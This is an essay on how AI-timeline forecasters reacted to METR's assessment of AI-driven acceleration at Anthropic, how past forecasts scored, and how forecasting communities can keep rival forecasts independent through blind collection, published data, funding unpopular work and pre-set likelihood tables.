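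Outsiders could not check the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, both important for forecasting what happens next. METR warned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa adds that METR's team did not reach a unanimous conclusion, and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other companies go faster.

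Some of this evidence was three months old. In August, Anthropic had published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Forecasters outside the company could not react to any of this until November, when they all learned of it on the same day.

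### How forecasters used it

The AI Futures Project wanted to know how much AI itself was speeding up progress, and derived a figure of 1.7 from METR's estimates. One can get close to this by taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The same formula gives 1.2 if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3. The low figure would not have been surprising, because Ryan Greenblatt, as Mowshowitz notes, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

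A speed-up of 1.7 was a great surprise. Lifland and colleagues report that even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given it a chance of less than 4% only three months earlier. Someone with a credence of 0.04 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24 to reach 0.5. METR's access to Anthropic may justify a ratio that high, but a range that includes 1.3 makes it less obvious. (The forecasters had never trusted their model completely, so they needed less than this.)

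The group published their new forecast five days after METR's report. They warned that they might have made modelling errors in their haste, but thought it very unlikely that these undermined the main conclusions. They used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date | Main input |
|---|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of AI progress |
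| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | Self-reports |
| Extending the share of research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 | Anthropic's graph |
| Extending the extra speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Self-reports, or an assumption that automation began to matter only in the past year |
| Keeping only the AI Futures Model's simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

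The dates fall within about 18 months of each other, but this agreement offers limited reassurance because the methods draw heavily on evidence about one company, Anthropic. The group acknowledges that Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The last method's result is also sensitive to its inputs. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because histories that fit both figures tend to have slower growth.

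Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Her argument starts from the fact that better software is only one source of AI progress, alongside more computing power for training. For overall progress to double without extra growth in training compute, software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She then assumed that

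rate of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays on trend, labour must increase by the square of the acceleration in software. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 for that acceleration to allow for uncertainty, which gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9. She raised this to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as research advances, and noted that this was close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

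Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. Her figures of 2.5 to 3 imply that software normally accounts for between half and two-thirds of progress. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, software has to improve 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast. That requires a labour speed-up of only 2.1 to 2.6 times, which no longer matches the staff polls.

Tadepalli's second objection concerns experimental compute, the other term under the square root in Cotra's formula. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation for the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks experimental compute probably drove some of it. If experimental compute had doubled relative to its trend, the formula would require only half as large an increase in labour. AI would then account for less of the acceleration, and progress would depend more on how quickly Anthropic could keep adding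 computers.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, distinguished two conclusions that others had treated as one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more inclined to think that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more inclined to think that progress would then explode. A doubling without an obvious shortage of experimental compute is evidence against the view of economists who expected severe bottlenecks from the start. It doesn't rule out later bottlenecks, which Davidson had always considered more plausible. In a revised version published six days later, he added that the first conclusion depended on taking METR's report at face value.

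Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, Cotra and Kokotajlo were all leading names in Clarke's 2022 survey, but their forecasts were not independent. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland had commented on Cotra's post before publishing their own.

### Catching up or overreacting

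On one reading, forecasters should have made November's correction sooner. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and AI companies had been warning for months that their internal evidence pointed to fast progress. Forecasters may have discounted these warnings because companies benefit from seeming to be ahead. When METR, which they trusted, reached a similar conclusion, they made several months of updates at once.

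Forecasters had thought carefully before discounting the companies' predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that Anthropic's prediction was unlikely to come true. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland, among others, commented on it before publication, so the people who shortened their timelines together in November had earlier been willing to help improve an argument against an especially early date.

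Some independent evidence also supports an acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted held-back results, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the study does not support METR's later judgement that AI was now causing most of it.

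The forecasters do not look locked in so far, because they moved their dates by years in response to one report. Premature consensus remains possible, since so much of the movement depended on evidence that only METR and Anthropic could examine. A contrary result of similar quality would be a better test. If another evaluator with the same access found an acceleration of 1.3, forecasters who follow the evidence should lengthen their timelines about as readily as they shortened them.

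### How earlier forecasts have scored

Many forecasts from 2025 can now be checked. Todd took part in LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who predict AI's progress, and compared some of its forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
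| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

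All five errors were underestimates of progress. By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who follows AI closely, had put the chance of AI solving a famous problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

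These five or six misses are related. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, so when the new trend continued, his forecasts were repeatedly too low. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. Todd's comparison is partly a review of his own record, and 18 months of unusually fast progress would make almost any cautious forecaster's record look poor.

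Even so, the scores are evidence against the worry that reading the same forums gave people falsely short timelines. If it had, forum readers should have expected faster progress than occurred, and people who don't read the forums should have done better. But the public and the superforecasters in fact did worse. The AI Futures Project's scenario was slightly too fast overall but too low on revenue. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd found that company leaders' predictions were also fairly good if one assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18.

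However, short-run scores are a poor guide to later milestones. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, including people who badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability. Someone who had foreseen the benchmark scores could easily have expected much more disruption than has occurred.

AI's ability also varies widely between kinds of task. Redwood Research estimates that time horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, whereas the forecast had been about 4 times. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons seem to be 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's. The same models may therefore have horizons 40 to 60 times longer on the first kind of task than on the second. Most benchmarks resemble the easily checked tasks, because benchmark tasks have to be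 scored. A milestone such as Top-Expert-Dominating AI also requires AI to do tasks that are harder to check.

### The spread of forecasts now

In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for the Automated Coder were two years apart. In November, they both thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027. An AI that can replace a company's researchers can presumably do its programming too, so their medians for an Automated Coder should now both fall before 2028 and can't be much more than a year apart. The spread within this group has narrowed sharply, and the forecasters can't fully examine the reason they give for it.

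Forecasters elsewhere in the community still disagree. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027. Patel's date of 2030 would have seemed early a few years ago, but it is late compared with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In June, Scott Alexander's median for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs was 2034. Differences in milestones explain part of this range, but AI Futures Project members disagreed even about the same milestone, giving probabilities from 35% to 65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

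The outside forecasts that Todd scored all predate METR's report, and most concern benchmarks or revenue, so they can't show whether the public and superforecasters have also changed their forecasts since then. They do show that a community can't rely on outsiders to supply the half of the distribution missing from its own forecasts. The 2024 survey drew on more than 1,000 researchers, who presumably had varied sources and opinions, yet its median forecast for a famous mathematics problem was still about 28 years too late.

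## Ways to keep rival forecasts under test

Suppose an evaluator is about to publish a report estimating that AI has tripled the speed of research at a leading company. If forecasters treat it as they treated METR's November assessment, many will read it the same day and revise their dates within a week, watching one another as they do. The models and experiments suggest five ways to keep rival forecasts under test: loosening the links between groups, collecting forecasts before the report comes out, publishing data instead of dates, paying for unpopular work, and deciding in advance how much the evidence should count.

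Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, offer a standard for judging such measures. A gambler facing several slot machines does well by playing the most promising one nearly all the time and occasionally trying another, perhaps less often as evidence builds up. A perfectly coordinated community could do the same without needing anyone to be stubborn or badly informed. It would share every result and have most people work on the most promising theory and a few on the others.

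Many mechanisms that help simulated scientists are crude by comparison. Mild confirmation bias helps, as does moderate distrust between groups. If a dominant group ignores a marginalised one, the marginalised group can end up with more accurate beliefs because it learns from everybody's results. These mechanisms keep unpopular options under test for longer, but none limits the testing to what is useful. They also depend on bad reasoning or injustice, which few people would recommend as policy.

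### Fewer or slower links

Loosening links addresses the Zollman effect because a misleading result then reaches fewer of the people who might stop testing because of it. The evaluator could send the report to half of the forecasting groups in March and the other half in June. If the first groups found a mistake, the others would see only the corrected version. That could matter because corrections spread poorly. In a model Zollman describes, people pick up a retraction only if they had already picked up the false claim, so the retraction reaches fewer people than the claim did.

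But the delay would hold back a sound report as long as a misleading one, and nobody knows in advance which it is. Wu and O'Connor also doubt that anyone could enforce such limits. Scientists want to share their findings, and slowing them down might mean holding fewer conferences or publishing journals less often. On a forum, one leaked copy would end the embargo. Wu and O'Connor conclude that artificial limits on communication usually do more harm than good, partly because of Rosenstock and colleagues' objection that the limits withhold data when data are scarcest.

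They make an exception for temporary isolation. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately to turn the same observations into a picture of a black hole. Each used its own method, tried it on practice data and saw the others' pictures only at the end. The pictures were similar, which was good evidence because no team could have copied another's mistake. Three forecasting groups could likewise spend two weeks estimating the speed-up from the evaluator's raw data, without contact. They would duplicate some work, but comparing their estimates would show how much the answer depends on who does the analysis. This would not preserve rival theories, though, since all three groups would be measuring the same thing.

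Longer separation can divide a community permanently. Suppose one camp has a credence of 0.7 in the fast view and another has 0.3. Two new results each double the odds on the fast view, and two others each halve them. Someone who counts all four keeps their original credence. But if each camp counts only the two results that favour its view, the first moves to 0.90 and the second to 0.10. Wu and O'Connor report that camps move apart like this in simulations when confirmation bias is strong, and that very high distrust between groups also harms learning. Zollman's handbook chapter compares three quite different models that all produce polarisation in much the same way, as communities form whose members trust each other and distrust everyone else. A divided community keeps both views under test, but at least one camp never learns from the results.

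### Collecting forecasts before the report comes out

Forecasters who write down their estimates before they see a report can't copy it or count it twice. This addresses both information cascades and the influence of hubs. The best evidence comes from finance. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied Estimize, a website where professionals, students and others forecast companies' earnings. They hid the existing forecasts for randomly chosen companies from randomly chosen users, recorded the users' predictions, then revealed the forecasts and let the users revise.

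Users who could see other forecasts were individually more accurate, but their average was less accurate than the average of forecasts made blind. In a pilot with 13 companies, the blind average beat the revised average ten times, lost twice and tied once. The advantage is useful but modest. According to the Mendoza School of Business, where Da works, the site's users beat Wall Street's consensus 64% of the time when they couldn't see each other's estimates and 57% of the time when they could.

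An invented example shows how individuals can improve while the group gets worse. A hundred forecasters have independent errors with a standard deviation of 6 years, and a report has an error of 4 years. Each forecaster then moves their forecast halfway to the report's.

| | Typical error of one forecaster | Typical error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the report | 6.0 years | 0.6 years |
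| After moving halfway to it | 3.6 years | 2.0 years |

Each forecaster was right to read the report, but they now all share its error. Averaging their forecasts had been cancelling out their individual errors, but it doesn't remove an error they all share.

Da and Huang also found that the most influential users were no more accurate than others, although people gave less weight to their own information after seeing an influential user's forecast. When a company's shares were falling but influential users were optimistic, the final consensus tended to be worse.

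For the hypothetical report, someone would have to ask forecasters for their estimates the week before publication and release the answers alongside it. A second round a week later would show how far each person had moved. The delay is trivial, but the benefit may be smaller than on Estimize. Estimize users forecast hundreds of companies and soon learn the results, and some may know things about a company that others don't. AI forecasters have already read many of the same reports, and collecting their answers separately can't undo that.

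Metaculus hides the community's combined prediction for certain periods, which makes it harder to score well by copying. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, receive feedback and answer again over several rounds, and cites a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI's future. Anonymity stops people from deferring to a famous name, but the method aims at consensus, so anyone who wants independent opinions should keep the first-round answers.

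LEAP, the panel in which Todd took part, surveys its members every month and sometimes repeats a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The scale runs to 10, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages rose only slightly, but 15% of people moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point. A record of each person's changes can show who responds well to new evidence, which a single consensus figure can't.

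The panel also gives much later dates than the best-known forecasters do. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. However, the question asked when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, so panellists had to forecast each other's opinions as well as progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute had already misreported the answers to a similarly worded question, which asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of several scenarios. It first reported these percentages as the scenarios' probabilities, then revised its report after readers pointed out the error, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

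Such panels are expensive. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create a panel of AI experts. Forecasters can instead, at no cost, separate their own view from what they have picked up from others. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Broad Timelines* usually states probabilities a little closer to their own view to avoid starting a cascade. Including other people's opinions would make this forecaster's distribution slightly wider and its median later. The forecaster admits that the two are hard to separate, because talking to many people also shaped their "own" view. Forecasters could publish both numbers so that readers can choose the one they need.

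### Publishing data and code instead of a headline date

Publishing the evidence is a way to address cascades and double counting. The evaluator's summary would give benchmark scores, the analysis code and the range of answers under different assumptions, but no date. Readers who wanted a date would have to choose their own assumptions and work it out.

Visitors to the AI Futures Project's website can switch between its three methods and see how much the choice matters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports two corrections to the group's model. The model had left out the time it takes to retrain AI systems after their algorithms improve, which made progress after the Automated Coder look too fast. It had also assumed that AI was not yet speeding up AI research, an approximation that was becoming less accurate and would have made some forecast dates too early. The group found these problems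 itself, but an outsider could look for similar ones in a published model, whereas someone with only a forecast date could not tell whether the mistakes affected it.

Most people won't run the code, but somebody will turn the data into a date within hours, and that date may spread as widely as an official one would have. Publishing everything also doesn't prevent the Zollman effect, and could strengthen it by connecting evaluators who previously saw little of each other's work.

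Companies often hold the most informative data. Wu and O'Connor describe simulations in which a small group of industry scientists reads everyone else's results but keeps its own secret. The secretive group tends to reach the truth more often. Because the others see less evidence, they spend longer testing inferior options, and the secretive group learns from those tests. The scientists who share may end up preferring the worse theory. Wu and O'Connor suggest making companies publish after a set period, so that research still gives them a temporary advantage. A company that redacted evidence from an AI report could be required to release that evidence a year later. That might be too late for forecasters who expect AI research to be automated within the year, but releasing it sooner could help rival companies develop AI faster.

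### Paying for work that most people think less promising

Funding unpopular work directly counteracts the Zollman effect, because someone keeps testing theories that others have abandoned, and everyone can still share all their results. Wu and O'Connor consider it one of the most promising measures. They propose that funders give most of their money to the theories that look best and smaller amounts to the others. After our report, a funder might spend nine-tenths of its budget on following it up and the rest on people who think it is wrong. Those people might test whether extra computing power explains the speed-up, or whether the speed-up disappears on messier tasks.

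Suppose a $1 million test has a 5% chance of exposing a mistake that would otherwise waste $50 million of other people's work. The test saves $2.5 million on average, so it is well worth funding. But 19 times out of 20 the researchers will find nothing and get little credit. Few people will volunteer for this, so Wu and O'Connor suggest compensating researchers who take such risks and giving long-term grants to laboratories that can't easily change subject.

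Funders must also decide which unpopular ideas deserve money, and reviewers tend to prefer safe and familiar ones. One solution is a lottery in which the funder rejects clearly weak applications, perhaps accepts a few outstanding ones, and draws lots among the rest, possibly giving better odds to the approaches it prefers. The initial screening can still reproduce reviewers' biases. Funders may also choose research that serves their interests. Tobacco companies once paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Similarly, an AI company could fund sincere forecasters whose methods produce the dates it prefers.

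Trying unpopular methods is less risky in forecasting than in medicine, because testing an unpromising forecasting method mostly wastes time, while testing an unpromising drug may harm a patient. Clarke supports some division of labour in a footnote to *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, saying that people should do serious work based on different assumptions about timelines, and that in practice whole groups will often share an assumption.

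Forecasters can also preserve a variety of methods by being slower to adopt the most successful one. *Better than Best* describes simulations of complex problem-solving in which groups whose members switched to a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available. A forecaster could similarly adopt any method with a better record than their own, even if that record isn't the best.

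### Agreeing in advance how much evidence should count

The data standards that Rosenstock and colleagues proposed address the Zollman effect by preventing a few unlucky results from ending a line of research. They could also keep forecasters from overreacting to a dramatic report or underreacting to an unwelcome one.

Before the report appears, a forecaster could write down how likely each possible finding would be if the fast view were right, and how likely if the slow view were right. Here is an invented example for someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 in the fast view.

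| Speed-up the report finds | Probability on the fast view | Probability on the slow view | New credence in the fast view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.3 | 10% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 1.3 to 2 | 40% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Above 2 | 50% | 20% | 0.71 |

The report's finding of a threefold speed-up would then raise the forecaster's credence to 0.71, however exciting everyone else found it. The forecaster could also decide beforehand to give half weight to evidence that outsiders can't check, in which case the credence would rise only to 0.61.

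METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in a pilot survey. They asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what each of several hypothetical results would imply about the acceleration of AI progress and its effects on society. Such a survey also shows where people disagree about what a result would mean, before anyone has a result to defend.

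Kokotajlo uses a looser rule, adjusting his dates to the measured pace of events relative to *AI 2027*. In August, a pace of 75% implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027, while 60% implied early 2028. The rule still leaves room for judgement because the pace depends on how one measures it.

No table will list every possible finding, and a forecaster who sticks to the table will respond badly when a report contains a kind of evidence nobody thought of. It is also safer for people to write their own tables than to adopt a common one, because if a shared rule is wrong, they will all make the same mistake.

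### Speed and reliability

Measures that slow agreement are riskier when the event may be near. In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, the cycle took roughly 99 times as long on average to settle as the complete network of 100 researchers. Rounds in the simulations have no fixed length, but as an illustration, if each lasted three months, the complete network would take 5 years on average and the cycle about 494. If each lasted a day, the cycle would take about five and a half years.

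Real choices would be less extreme. Suppose a closely connected community reaches a verdict in two and a half years and is right 85% of the time, while a loosely connected one takes five years and is right 95% of the time. The verdict helps only if it is right and comes before the event. Two forecasters who expect the event at different times could disagree about which community is better.

| Forecaster's chance that the event comes within 2.5 years / 5 years | Chance of a useful verdict, closely connected | Chance of a useful verdict, loosely connected |
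|---|---|---|
| 25% / 50% | 64% | 48% |
| 2% / 5% | 83% | 90% |

The right number of links therefore depends on when the event will happen, which is what the community is trying to find out. Collecting forecasts a week early or writing down a table of likelihoods avoids this problem, since neither takes long enough to matter, whether the event is near or far off.

### The case for doing nothing

If the problem is easy, or evidence keeps arriving regardless of what forecasters believe, a connected community will correct itself, and limits on sharing will only delay the correction. Wu and O'Connor accept that diversity may matter little when one test can decide between two theories. Timelines partly fit this case, since the fast and slow views are competing predictions about the same future. Sometimes a field has too much disagreement. Wu and O'Connor see no need to promote diversity of opinion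 about whether humans are warming the climate, and suggest that funders might do better to spend less on fringe research in such cases.

However, people rarely know how hard a problem is while they are still working on it. Wu and O'Connor imagine a new drug that does worse than the old one, so doctors stop studying it. But the new drug would have worked extremely well combined with another therapy, so the comparison was harder than it looked. A forecasting method could be abandoned in the same way if it performs badly alone but would be useful alongside data that nobody has collected yet. That is a reason to keep a few people working on it, but not to hide anyone's results from them.
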